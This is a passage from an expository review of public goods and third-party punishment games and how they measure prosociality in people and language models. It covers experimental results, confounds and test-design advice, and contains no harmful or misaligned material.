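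Letting members punish each other can prevent this decline. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000), Fehr and Gächter let members see each other's contributions and pay to reduce each other's earnings. In groups that stayed together, contributions rose close to the full endowment with punishment and fell towards zero without it. Punishment also raised contributions when the groups changed every round, even though a punisher was unlikely to benefit from the free rider's later contributions.

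### Kindness or confusion

Some people may contribute because they don't realize that it lowers their own earnings. In *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments: Kindness or Confusion?* (1995), Andreoni tested this by paying some participants according to how their earnings ranked against those of others. Contributing could then only hurt a participant's rank, and the group had nothing to gain from cooperation. From the contributions that remained, Andreoni estimated that on average about three-quarters of participants cooperate in the ordinary game, about half of them because they are confused and the other half because they understand the incentives and choose to be kind.

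In *Prosocial preferences do not explain human cooperation in public-goods games* (Burton-Chellew and West, 2013), some participants put money into a "black box" that paid out by the rules of a public goods game, without knowing that other people were involved. They contributed about as much as participants who knew they were in a group. Participants who were shown how their contributions benefited others contributed less. On this view, the usual decline in contributions occurs because people gradually learn how to earn more, rather than because free riders disappoint them.

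The black box result shows that a contribution alone is weak evidence of prosociality. It doesn't prove that everyone in the ordinary game is confused, since similar average contributions can come from different motives.

Experimenters try to rule out confusion by asking participants to calculate earnings before they play. A prompt in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) includes a worked example that could serve as such a question. Four players have $20 each, and each gets back half of the total contributions. A player who contributes $12 when the group contributes $20 in total earns (20 − 12) + 10, or $18. The question is safer as a separate test, because the number 12 might influence the model's contribution if it appeared in the game prompt.

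However, a player can do this calculation correctly and still believe that contributing more would pay. For the 100-point game above, a tester could ask a model:

1. How much do you earn if you contribute 40 points and the other three contribute 60 in total? (110)
2. If you contribute 10 points more and the others change nothing, what happens to your earnings? (They fall by 5.)
3. Which contribution earns you the most, whatever the others do? (0)
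4. Which contributions give the group the most in total? (100 from everyone)

The third question matters most, because a model that answers it correctly and then contributes is more likely to be giving up points knowingly. The tester should ask these questions in separate conversations, since answering them might encourage the model to keep its points.

The tester can also adapt the black box for models by replacing the other players with a program whose shares of the pot go to nobody, while keeping the model's own payoffs the same. If the model contributes as much as before, concern for the other players can't explain its contribution.

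### Reasoning models in six games

The public goods game is central to the debate about whether reasoning makes models selfish. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado first tested GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, in the 100-point game described above. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly, but in 33% when the prompt required 15 steps of reasoning. Most of the drop came within the first five or six steps. Asking GPT-4o to reconsider its first answer also lowered its cooperation rate by 57.7%.

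Li and Shirado then compared a reasoning and a non-reasoning model from each of five families in six games. For Claude and Qwen, they used the same model with extended thinking on or off. The table shows the results for the three cooperation games, with the non-reasoning model first. The last two columns show how many times out of 100 each model cooperated.

| Models | Average share given as dictator | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods |
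|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 50% / 42% | 95 / 16 | 96 / 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 47% / 30% | 96 / 3 | 100 / 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 49% / 28% | 3 / 0 | 23 / 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off / on | 41% / 32% | 100 / 96 | 99 / 93 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking off / on | 50% / 10% | 100 / 0 | 64 / 0 |

The other three games measured punishment. In one, the model was generous to a partner who then gave it nothing, and it could pay to punish that partner. The reasoning version punished less often in every model family. Results were mixed in the ultimatum game, where the model stated the lowest offer it would accept, and in the game that measured punishment by an uninvolved observer.

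Reasoning models cooperated less in every family, but the size of the difference varied widely. Claude still contributed in 93 of 100 trials with extended thinking, while DeepSeek-V3 rarely contributed even without reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 also gave away almost half of its points as a dictator, so a general unwillingness to share can't alone explain its low contributions.

Finally, Li and Shirado tested groups of four made up of GPT-4o, o1 or both over ten rounds, with 100 runs of each combination. Groups of only GPT-4o earned an average total of 3,932 points, compared with 740 for groups of only o1. These totals seem to include only the points created by doubling the pot, because four players who always contributed would create 4,000.

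In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o, at least in the early rounds, because it benefited from GPT-4o's contributions. But GPT-4o then contributed less, and groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall. In groups with two copies of each model, cooperation fell from 57.5% to below 50%. o1 contributed somewhat more when it played with GPT-4o, so both models seem to have adjusted to the other players.

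### Choosing a group with punishment

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let models choose whether to join a group that allowed punishment. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every copy had 20 tokens, joined one of two groups, and decided how much to contribute to that group's pot. The experimenters multiplied each pot by 1.6.

Members of one group could then spend up to 20 additional tokens on rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took away three. Members of the other group could do neither. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues identified four patterns of behaviour:

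| Pattern | Models | Average contribution, out of 20 | How often they chose the group with rewards and punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly cooperative | DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B | 13.7 to 18.7 | 59% to nearly 100% |
| Increasingly uncooperative | o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% |
| Unchanging | o3-mini at low and medium reasoning effort | 9.3 and 11.1 | 43% and 100% |
| Unstable | o1-preview, o3-mini at high reasoning effort | 9.2 and 12.6 | 48% and 70% |

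The first pattern includes all the non-reasoning models and none of the reasoning ones. The evidence for the last pattern is weak because high costs limited both of its models to a single run, while the other models had five.

The experiment followed an earlier one with people by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006). In that study, nearly 93% of participants had chosen the group with rewards and punishment by the final rounds, and the average contribution was 18.3 tokens. Llama contributed slightly more. To encourage cooperation, people assigned 1.66 punishments for every reward, while every model used more rewards than punishments.

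Contributions are harder to interpret in this design, because a selfish player may contribute to earn rewards or avoid punishment. If all seven players join the same group, a player gets back 1.6/7, or about 0.23, of each token they contribute. Contributing all 20 tokens lowers a player's earnings by about 15 tokens. Receiving about 15 more reward tokens or five fewer punishment tokens would offset this loss. A player alone in a group gets back 1.6 tokens for each one contributed, so even a selfish player should then contribute everything.

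Llama's stated reasons suggest that it partly misunderstood these incentives. In one round, its explanation was that contributing all its tokens would "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". The explanation also mentioned rewards from the other players, but a larger pot doesn't in itself make the contributor richer when several players share it. To find out how much of Llama's cooperation came from this mistake, a tester would need to remove the rewards and punishments and ask Llama which contribution would earn it the most.

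### Whether models' contributions decline

Bin Tareaf tested twelve open-weight models in August 2026. Four copies of a model played ten rounds, with 20 points each per round and a marginal per-capita return of 0.4. Eleven models completed enough runs to compare with people. In the first round, eight of them contributed an average within 10 percentage points of the 50% that people contribute, a margin Bin Tareaf had set in advance. By the last round, none was that close to the 15% that people contribute.

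Seven models contributed more at the end than at the start, and three contributed the same amount at both points. Google's Gemma 2 9B, for example, rose from 50% to 99%. Only Qwen3-32B declined, from 15% to zero, so no model reproduced both the human starting point and the human decline. A simple program that imitated conditional cooperators came much closer to the human pattern, falling from 48% to 7%.

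Even the first-round agreement with human results may be superficial. Qwen3-14B contributed exactly half in every baseline run, possibly just because half is the middle of the range. People in a group that averages 50% usually contribute different amounts, and these differences help start the decline in contributions.

The models also differed from people in how they responded to the option to punish. It usually raises people's contributions, but it lowered final contributions in four of the nine models for which Bin Tareaf could make the comparison. The models that spent the most on punishment also had the largest drops in contributions, although low contributions may have prompted some of the punishment.

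Cooperation did decline in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), in which three models played ten rounds in groups of three. It began at roughly 40–60% and fell more steeply with Vietnamese prompts than with English ones. Bin Tareaf's models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, and the only reasoning model completed just one run of the public goods game, so the benchmark provides little evidence about larger models or the effect of reasoning.

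### Does deliberation make models selfish?

Li and Shirado took their title from Rand, Greene and Nowak's *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (2012), which found that people who decided faster in a public goods game contributed more. The parallel suggests that both people and models give by default and become selfish when they think. Reasoning steps reduced cooperation in GPT-4o, and extended thinking reduced Qwen's contributions from 64 in 100 trials to none. This evidence gives the idea some support for models, but there are several other explanations.

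One possible explanation is that reasoning helps a model calculate payoffs. A model that contributes because it overestimates its own return may stop once it calculates correctly. This can't explain the whole pattern, because the reasoning models also gave less in the dictator game, where giving obviously lowers the dictator's earnings. But o1 gave only 8 percentage points less than GPT-4o as a dictator and contributed to the pot 76 percentage points less often, so calculation may still have mattered. Part of this difference could also come from the all-or-nothing choice, which can turn a small change in preference into a large change in behaviour.

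A tester can check this explanation by multiplying the pot by five instead of two. With four players, each point contributed then returns 1.25 points to the player who contributed it, so a selfish player should contribute everything. If reasoning lowers contributions in the ordinary game but raises them in this one, the model is probably trying to increase its own payoff. If reasoning lowers contributions in both games, selfishness alone can't explain the change.

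The order of the options may also have exaggerated the effect. Li and Shirado always listed cooperation first in the public goods game and the prisoner's dilemma. In Bin Tareaf's version of the prisoner's dilemma, swapping the options reduced cooperation by 58 percentage points in Qwen3-14B and 40 in Llama 3.1. If reasoning makes a model less likely to pick the first option automatically, measured cooperation could fall without the model becoming more selfish.

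Reasoning may also change how the model interprets the task. The prompt for the public goods game didn't tell GPT-4o to maximize its own points, but one of its chains of thought ended with a step about maximizing self-interest. Li and Shirado suggest that reasoning methods may encourage this, because developers often test them on competitive tasks. A tester could add a sentence to half of the prompts saying that the game has no right answer. If this raises contributions mainly in the reasoning model, that model was probably treating the game as a problem to solve.

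Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues provide evidence that writing out reasons doesn't always make a model contribute less. They asked every model to explain its choices, and the non-reasoning models still cooperated. o3-mini's average contribution also rose from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens as its reasoning effort increased, although the last figure comes from the single run.

Differences in training may matter more than whether a model reasons. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that a model's developer explained more of the variation in cooperation and trust than its size, generation or reasoning ability. Four leading Anthropic models cooperated 69–71.5% of the time, compared with 1.5–6.3% for OpenAI's two newest small models.

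The claim about humans is also disputed. *When Is Prosocial Behavior Intuitive?* (D'Ecclesiis, Pancotto et al., 2026) reviews conflicting results, including a public goods experiment in which time pressure had no average effect on cooperation. In its own experiment, 652 people chose how to divide a fixed total among four players, so their choices didn't depend on beliefs about the others. Slower decisions were slightly less prosocial among people who tended to take others' perspectives, but there was no clear relationship among those who did so less.

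A model's chain of thought is also a poor equivalent of a person's response time, which can reflect how hard a choice is as well as how much the person deliberates. The results for models support the narrower conclusion that reasoning often lowered contributions in the models tested, most of which developers have since replaced. Anyone comparing a model before and after training should therefore keep the reasoning setting fixed, or test both versions with and without reasoning.

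### Asking what the model expects

A model that contributes 20 points is matching the others if it expects them to contribute 20 each, but it is leaving most of the contributing to them if it expects 80 from each. The tester should therefore ask how much the model expects the others to contribute on average, as well as how much it contributes itself.

The same question helps interpret the effect of training. Suppose a model's contribution rises from 20 to 60 points. If the contribution it expects from others also rises from 20 to 60, the training may have made it more optimistic about them without making it more willing to give. If it expected 60 both before and after training, a greater willingness to contribute is a better explanation. Kumar and colleagues' experiment with friendly and hostile documents, described in the first section, shows that training can change such expectations.

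The order of the questions could affect the answers. A model that has just contributed 20 points may predict 20 from the others to justify its choice, while a model that predicts first may then contribute the amount it predicted. Asking each question in a separate conversation avoids both problems, but the tester can then compare only averages, not individual answers.

It also helps to say who the other players are. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) tested 276 pairings of 23 models and found that similar models cooperated more with each other. A model that believes it is playing with copies of itself may expect them to choose as it does, which could give even a selfish model a reason to contribute.

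The most direct test of conditional cooperation is to state the others' contributions in the prompt, much as Fischbacher and colleagues did with their table. The tester can say that the other three have each contributed 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 points, using a new conversation for each amount. A free rider contributes nothing in every case, a conditional cooperator contributes more when the others contribute more, and a model with a fixed rule may contribute 50 every time. Because the model is told what the others contributed, differences in what it expects them to contribute can't explain the result.

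## Paying to punish unfairness to someone else

A player who punishes a free rider in a public goods game may just be angry about losing money. The third-party punishment game removes this motive, because the observer who can pay to reduce the dictator's earnings has lost nothing.

### The original design

Fehr and Fischbacher set out the standard version in *Third-party punishment and social norms* (2004). They ran it once with 66 students in Zurich, in anonymous groups of three:

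1. The dictator starts with 100 points, the observer with 50 and the recipient with nothing.
2. The dictator gives the recipient 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 points.
3. The observer can buy "deduction points". Each one costs the observer one point and removes three from the dictator.
4. Before learning the actual gift, the observer states how many deduction points they would buy after each possible gift.

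For every gift below 50 points, about 60% of observers paid to punish the dictator. They spent 14 points on average when the dictator gave nothing, about 2.8 points less for every 10 points given, and almost nothing after an equal split.

If a dictator gives 20 points and keeps 80, an observer punishing at the average rate spends about 8 points, which removes 24 from the dictator. The dictator ends with 56 points, the recipient with 20 and the observer with 42. The dictator still earns 6 points more than from an equal split, so this much punishment reduces the gain from selfishness but doesn't eliminate it. Dictators gave 24.5 points on average, about as much as in games without an observer.

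In another experiment, Fehr and Fischbacher compared observers with recipients who could punish their own dictators. The recipients punished so heavily that dictators earned the most by splitting equally.

How much participants punish also depends on where they live. In *Fairness Without Punishment*, Henrich and Henrich found that villagers on Yasawa Island in Fiji were much less willing to punish than students at an American university. A model that rarely punishes may therefore differ from students in Zurich but not from people in general.

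### Why one average is not enough

The table shows five ways an observer might respond to the six possible gifts. In every row, the observer spends an average of 7 points across the gifts.

| Pattern | Gift of 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the shortfall | 14 | 11.2 | 8.4 | 5.6 | 2.8 | 0 |
| The same for any unequal split | 8.4 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 0 |
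| Only when the recipient gets nothing | 42 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same for everyone | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| More for larger gifts | 0 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 8.4 | 11.2 | 14 |

On average, human observers deduct roughly in proportion to how far the dictator's gift falls short of an equal split. An observer who deducts the same amount from everyone isn't enforcing a norm of equal sharing, because dictators who follow the norm lose as much as those who break it. A model that spends more after larger gifts has probably misread the rules, perhaps by treating deduction points as a reward.

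The tester should therefore report how often the model pays anything, how much it spends after an equal split, and how much its spending rises with each 10 points of shortfall. How often it pays matters because an average can also combine very different answers. About 40% of Fehr and Fischbacher's observers spent nothing to punish a dictator who gave nothing, so the others must have spent an average of about 23 points.

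Asking a model about each gift in a separate conversation is safer, because a prompt that lists all six gifts may lead the model to produce a neat sequence of rising numbers.

### How enforcing a norm differs from generosity

The game is meant to measure willingness to give up points to enforce a norm. An observer who punishes loses points, as a player who gives does, but the recipient gets none of them. In the example above, the punishment lowers the three players' combined earnings from 150 points to 118. It could benefit only people outside the game, whom the dictator might treat better in future. An observer who cared only about increasing other players' earnings would never punish.

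Fehr and Schmidt's inequality formula also separates the two kinds of behaviour. As in the public goods game, *α* (the dislike of having less) and *β* (the dislike of having more) apply to average gaps. When the observer has less than the dictator and more than the recipient, buying one deduction point costs the observer one point, narrows the gap with the dictator by two and narrows the gap with the recipient by one. The observer's satisfaction changes by

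−1 + *α* + *β*/2

The observer therefore punishes if *α* + *β*/2 is above 1, and stops once their payoff equals the dictator's. Someone with both values at 0.6 would give half in the plain game, where only *β* matters, but would never punish as an observer.

The formula predicts that an observer who punishes a dictator for giving nothing will spend 25 points, which is close to the 23 calculated above. But it can't explain everything observers do. Fehr and Fischbacher also let observers punish players in a prisoner's dilemma. When both players had defected, they had 25 points each and the observer had 40, so punishing them could only widen the observer's lead. About 21% of observers punished them anyway.

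To check whether a model is enforcing a norm or reducing inequality, a tester can tell it that a computer chose the split at random. Nobody has then treated the recipient unfairly, so a model that deducts as many points as it does when a person chose the split is probably responding to the unequal amounts.

### Punishing to look trustworthy

People may also punish because it makes a good impression. In *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness*, Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) assume that some people gain more than others from being trustworthy, for instance because their partners are likely to reciprocate. These people also tend to gain more from punishing selfishness, since a grateful victim may return the favour. Punishing is therefore a sign of trustworthiness, and people who want to be trusted have a reason to punish.

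Jordan and colleagues tested this with pairs of online participants. In 790 of the pairs, the first participant could punish a stranger who had refused to share money with another stranger. The second participant learned whether the first had chosen to punish, and the two then played a trust game. In this game, the second could send money to the first, who could return some of it.

When punishing was the only way to make an impression on their partners, 41% of participants punished. Partners sent punishers 16 percentage points more of the available money than they sent non-punishers. This trust was justified, since punishers returned 8 percentage points more than non-punishers did.

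Other participants also played a separate round in which they could share money. Only 30% of these participants punished, and the punishers returned no more than those who didn't punish. Those who shared returned 22 percentage points more than those who didn't. Once partners could see whether someone had shared, knowing whether that person had punished added little. These results support the signalling account, but participants always knew that their partner would see their choice, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have punished in private.

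Fehr and Fischbacher's observers were anonymous and had no later partner to impress, but they may have brought habits from ordinary life into the lab. Pedersen, McAuliffe and McCullough (2018) suggest that observers who can do nothing except deduct points may also punish because they conclude that the experimenter expects some deductions.

In five experiments that gave fewer hints of this kind, participants punished a stranger who had insulted them, but generally didn't punish one who had insulted another stranger. This suggests that Fehr and Fischbacher's game overstates how often people punish on a stranger's behalf. But the experiments used insults rather than unfair divisions of money, so we can't infer from them how much of the punishment in the game came from its design.

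A prompt that offers a model only "punish" and "accept" gives the same hint. Fehr and Fischbacher avoided the word "punish" in their instructions, and a tester should do the same, especially with a model trained to avoid causing harm. Giving the observer something else to spend points on also weakens the hint.

### Letting the observer compensate the recipient

The most useful alternative is to let the observer compensate the recipient at the same rate, so that each point spent adds three to the recipient's earnings. The table shows the outcomes when the dictator has kept 80 points and the observer spends 8.

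| Observer's choice | Dictator | Recipient | Observer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 80 | 20 | 50 | 150 |
| Punish the dictator | 56 | 20 | 42 | 118 |
| Compensate the recipient | 80 | 44 | 42 | 166 |

The observer gives up the same number of points to punish as to compensate, and either choice narrows the gap between the dictator and the recipient from 60 points to 36. An observer who wants only to narrow that gap therefore has no reason to prefer one over the other. Choosing compensation suggests concern for the recipient or for the total number of points, while choosing punishment suggests that the observer wants the dictator to lose points.

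Jordan and colleagues' sharing option can't answer this question, because participants shared with someone other than the victim of the selfish choice.

The problem with compensation is that the observer may simply be giving money to someone who has little. Comparing the results with those from the version in which a computer chooses the split shows how much of the compensation this explains. If a model spends 8 points on compensation when the dictator chose the split and 7 when the computer did, only 1 point is a response to unfair treatment.

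### How models punish

In *Outraged AI*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared 1,017 people with four models in a simplified version of the game. In each of 60 rounds, one player proposed how to divide 30 points with another, with splits ranging from 15–15 to 20–10. An observer had 10 points and could either accept the division or pay a stated price of 0 to 9 points to cut the first player's earnings to zero. They ran each model 1,017 times, each time with a persona based on one participant's age, gender and answers to psychological questionnaires.

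People punished more often as the division became more unequal, and less often as the price of punishing rose. The models punished much more at 16–14 than at 15–15, and their punishment stayed high as the division became more unequal. All four models punished more than people did. The odds of punishing were about 12 times as high for o3-mini as for people, and about 45 times as high for DeepSeek-R1.

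A wish for equal outcomes can't explain this pattern. Punishing a 16–14 division leaves the players with 0 and 14 points, so the gap grows from 2 points to 14. Punishing a 20–10 division reverses the gap but leaves it at 10 points. The models seem to have followed a rule that any unfair division deserves punishment. But they couldn't impose a small penalty for a small offence in this game, so we can't tell whether they would have chosen one. Fehr and Fischbacher's deduction points would make it possible to test this.

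Wu and colleagues also asked participants and models to rate how they felt after seeing each division. They then trained a program to predict each choice from the division, the price and these ratings, and calculated how strongly each factor influenced the prediction. In the table, a negative number means a higher price made punishment less likely, and a larger positive number in the last column means reported emotion did more to increase punishment.

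| Participants | Influence of price | Influence of reported emotion |
|---|---|---|
| People | −0.29 | 0.19 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | −0.23 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | −0.18 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.09 | 0.44 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.14 | 0.08 |

The reasoning models responded to price more like people did. GPT-3.5 Turbo punished more when punishing cost more, which suggests it didn't treat the price as a reason to punish less.

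Asking about feelings increased punishment in both people and models. Wu and colleagues see this as evidence that emotion-like states influence the models' decisions. A simpler explanation is that the question implies that the division is supposed to be upsetting. In people, a maths question in the same format didn't increase punishment. A tester could try the maths question on a model too, and should leave questions about emotion out of the main test.

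*Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used almost the same game in ProSim, a system for simulating social behaviour. The study compared 104 people with 104 simulated people for each of five models. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o behaved most like people, although they punished very unfair divisions more often than people did. DeepSeek-V3 punished nearly all unfair divisions, largely regardless of the price. Llama 3 8B also punished often, and its decisions depended little on the price or the degree of unfairness. Qwen 2.5 7B rarely punished.

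DeepSeek-V3 behaved similarly in both experiments, but GPT-3.5 Turbo was among the most human-like models in ProSim and the least human-like in *Outraged AI*. The two experiments used different personas and randomness settings. The question about feelings may also have contributed, since it raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's punishment much more than people's. A ranking of models from one version of the game may not hold in another.

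Zhou and colleagues also asked the models how willing they would be to help in everyday situations, such as volunteering or donating. Qwen's average answer was close to people's and DeepSeek-V3's was lower, yet DeepSeek-V3 punished far more. Stated willingness to help poorly predicted how often these models punished.

In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025) repeated part of Jordan and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4o. The model could pay $2 to take $6 from a player who had kept all of their $10. Without a persona, it punished every time. Cross and colleagues then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 40 personas for GPT-4o to play, and also asked GPT-4o to think about what kind of person its partner was. With both changes, GPT-4o punished 64.8% of the time when a later partner would learn of the choice and 48.9% of the time when nobody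 would.

Cross and colleagues conclude that reputation accounts for the difference of 16 percentage points, and that much of the remaining punishment comes from a real preference for fairness. The first conclusion is reasonable for these simulated people. The second is weaker, because the personas strongly affected the punishment rate, and each persona had to describe its approach to fairness before choosing. The selfish player also always kept everything, so the experiment didn't test whether GPT-4o would punish less after a smaller offence or spare someone who shared equally.

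The price of punishment differs between experiments, which makes their results even harder to compare. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, reasoning models punished selfish partners less, but results were mixed when the models were uninvolved observers. An observer in that paper paid 6 points to remove 30, while the same deduction costs 10 points under Fehr and Fischbacher's rules. All the models in these experiments are also old.

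### What a change in punishment means

In the plain dictator game, a larger gift usually counts as a sign that a model has become more prosocial. A change in punishment is harder to interpret. A model that has become kinder might punish more because it cares about the recipient, or less because it dislikes harming anyone, including the dictator. If both effects occur at once, the amount of punishment may stay the same.

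To separate these explanations, the tester should add a condition in which the observer can only compensate the recipient, keeping the split and price the same. The table shows how different changes in a model would probably affect its spending in each condition.

| Change in the model | Observer can only punish | Observer can only compensate |
|---|---|---|
| Cares more about the recipient | Spends more | Spends more |
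| Dislikes harming anyone | Spends less | Spends the same |
| Both of the above | Could go either way | Spends more |
| Wants more strongly to make selfish players pay | Spends more | Spends the same |
| Is less willing to give up points | Spends less | Spends less |

For example, a model might spend 8 points in each condition before training. If it spends 3 on punishment and 12 on compensation after training, it has probably become more concerned about the recipient and more reluctant to cause harm. If it spends 3 in both conditions, the training may have made it less concerned about unfairness or less willing to spend points on anything. The plain dictator game can help distinguish these two explanations, because a model that has become less willing to spend points should also give less as a dictator.

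Testers should offer punishment and compensation in separate conditions, because an observer who can choose between them may switch from punishing to compensating even if it is just as willing to punish as before. A tester who also wants to know which option the model prefers can add a third condition that offers both.

Adding punishment to the other scores to get a single measure of prosociality would be a mistake, because kindness could make a model punish more or less. Punishment may also stay the same when giving changes, much as persona prompts have changed the offers a model makes but not which offers it rejects.

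## Whether the games measure one disposition

Researchers who use a battery of games assume that a single disposition influences choices in several of them. If this is true, a model that becomes more prosocial should give more to a stranger and contribute more to a shared pot. If choices in each game have separate causes, a higher score in one is weak evidence about the others. Researchers have tested this assumption more thoroughly on people than on models, usually by having the same people play several games and correlating their choices across games.

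### The cooperative phenotype

Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand made the best-known case for a single disposition in *Humans display a 'cooperative phenotype' that is domain general and temporally stable* (2014). They collected thousands of decisions from more than 1,400 people and found that those generous in one cooperation game tended to be generous in others. Choices made about four months apart correlated as strongly as choices in different games. Willingness to punish people who broke a norm did not correlate with cooperation.

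*Extending the Cooperative Phenotype* (Reigstad, Strømland and Tinghög, 2017) tested for the same pattern in four countries. The table shows how strongly giving in the dictator game correlated with contributions to a public good.

| Country | People who played both games | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 582 | 0.31 |
| Norway | 605 | 0.22 |
| Austria | 320 | 0.13 |
| Sweden | 199 | 0.12 |

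These correlations are weak. A correlation of 0.22 means that a person's gift accounts for only about 5% of the variation in contributions (0.22²). The Norwegian data suggest this is because one choice is a poor guide even to a similar choice by the same person. Giving in one dictator game had a correlation of just 0.25 with giving about four months later in another dictator game that included a chance to punish.

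When two games measure a disposition with some error, the correlation between their scores is

*r*<sub>observed</sub> = *r*<sub>true</sub> × √(*R*₁*R*₂)

where *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the games' reliabilities, meaning how strongly each score correlates with a repeat of itself. In the experiment with students described in the section on repetition, two gifts by the same person seven months apart had a correlation of 0.33. If both games had that reliability, an observed correlation of 0.22 would correspond to 0.67 between the underlying dispositions. The real reliabilities may differ, but a weak correlation between two single choices clearly doesn't rule out a shared cause.

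Reigstad and colleagues also present evidence that cooperation is stable over time. Norwegians who neither gave nor contributed anything in the first survey cooperated at a rate of about 30% in the second, compared with about 50% for those who had done both. A second measure is less convincing. It subtracts the difference between a person's average choices in the two surveys from 1, and 71% of people scored above 0.67, but two numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1 would do so about 55% of the time.

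Two other experiments support the idea of a general disposition. In *Is behavioral pro-sociality game-specific?*, Yamagishi, Mifune and colleagues (2013) had the same people play five games, several months apart so that one game was less likely to influence the next. They still found strong consistency in behavior. In *Unravelling the many facets of human cooperation in an experimental study*, each participant faced ten situations, including tests of generosity, trust and free-riding, and also behaved fairly consistently.

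However, behaviour that is consistent on average can still include many exceptions. In Mullett, McDonald and Brown's *Cooperation in public goods games* (2019), people's average cooperation in one task predicted their cooperation in another, yet 28% of responses clearly reversed a preference shown in the other task. In *Humans display a reduced set of consistent behavioral phenotypes in dyadic games* (2016), Poncela-Casasnovas, Gutiérrez-Roig and colleagues propose a small number of behavioural types instead of a single scale from selfish to cooperative. On this view, two people with the same average score could follow different rules, and a change that affects one might not affect the other.

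### More than one kind of prosociality

*The Structure of Human Prosociality* (Böckler, Tusche and Singer, 2016) compared 14 measures in two samples totalling 329 people. Besides economic games, the measures included questionnaires, donations to charity and a computer game in which players could spend keys to clear another player's path through a maze. The table shows some of the correlations.

| Measures compared | First sample | Second sample |
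|---|---|---|
| Dictator giving and helping in the maze | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Dictator giving and generous choices in hypothetical divisions | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| Dictator giving and donations to charity | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Dictator giving and self-reported helpfulness | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Dictator giving and third-party punishment | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Punishing on one's own behalf and on someone else's | 0.58 | 0.64 |

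People who punished in one game tended to punish in the other, but punishment was only weakly related to giving. Reigstad and colleagues likewise found almost no correlation in Norway between punishment and either dictator giving or public goods contributions. But punishing was free in their study, so the result doesn't show who would pay to punish.

Böckler and colleagues used factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden causes behind many correlated measures. They identified four kinds of prosociality: altruistic, norm-based, strategic and self-reported. Scores on the four did not correlate with one another. Women described themselves as more prosocial than men did, but scored lower on altruistic behaviour.

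The evidence for exactly four kinds is poor. In the second sample, the statistical model could fit the data only by giving some measures negative unexplained variance, which is impossible. Critics reanalysed the correlations without the norm-based and strategic measures, and explained the rest fairly well with one general factor and a second factor for the games and similar tasks. The number of dispositions therefore depends partly on the statistical model. The evidence that punishment is separate from giving is stronger, because the separation is visible in the correlations themselves.

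One of the problems also affects the scores in a battery. Böckler and colleagues measured strategic giving as the gift when the recipient could punish minus the gift in the plain game. This difference had a correlation of −0.51 with the plain gift in the first sample. Subtraction alone can produce such a result. If two games have equally variable gifts that correlate at *ρ*, the correlation between the plain gift and the difference is

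−√((1 − *ρ*)/2)

which is −0.5 when *ρ* is 0.5. The need, repetition and reputation effects also subtract the plain gift, so across a group of models they will tend to be smaller in models that give more in the plain game. A tester who wants to know whether the games share a cause should correlate the gifts themselves.

Even a strong correlation across people between kinds of prosociality wouldn't show that changing one kind in a person changes the others. Tall people tend to weigh more, but gaining weight doesn't make anyone taller. Böckler, Tusche and colleagues (2018), in *Distinct mental trainings differentially affect altruistically motivated, norm motivated, and self-reported prosocial behaviour*, ran a nine-month experiment comparing training in attention, in social emotions and in understanding other people's thoughts. They found that the three had different effects on the different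 kinds of prosociality. Training a model could likewise change some scores in a battery and not others, even if the battery is sound.

### Predicting what people do outside the games

In *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games* (2019), Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez tested the same people in games and in real situations, and also asked them about their past behaviour. Their choices in the games poorly explained both what they did in the real situations and the past behaviour they reported.

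Other researchers have found a connection between giving in the dictator game and behaviour outside it. Franzen and Pointner (2013), for example, sent people misdirected letters containing money and found that those who had been generous as dictators were more likely to return them. The connection seems to depend on which real behaviour is measured, since people who receive such a letter are tempted to keep the money, much as they are in the dictator game, while other kinds of helping may depend more on having time or noticing that somebody needs help.

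*Personality and Prosocial Behavior* (Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet, 2020) combined 770 studies of how personality traits relate to choices in six kinds of game. The correlations ranged from −0.18 to 0.26. Thielmann and colleagues argue that a trait can influence behaviour only when the situation lets people act on it. A tendency to exploit others can affect choices in the dictator game because the recipient is powerless, whereas distrust matters little there but a great deal in a trust game. The traits that predicted choices mostly fitted this account.

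Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez tested whether behavior in games predicts conduct elsewhere, while Thielmann and colleagues tested whether personality predicts behavior in games. The personality results make it plausible that games measure something real about people, but they don't answer Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez's objection that the scores are of little use for predicting what a particular person will do outside the game.

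Combining games should help, because errors in separate choices partly cancel out. If *k* games have an average correlation of *r* with one another, the reliability of their average is

*kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

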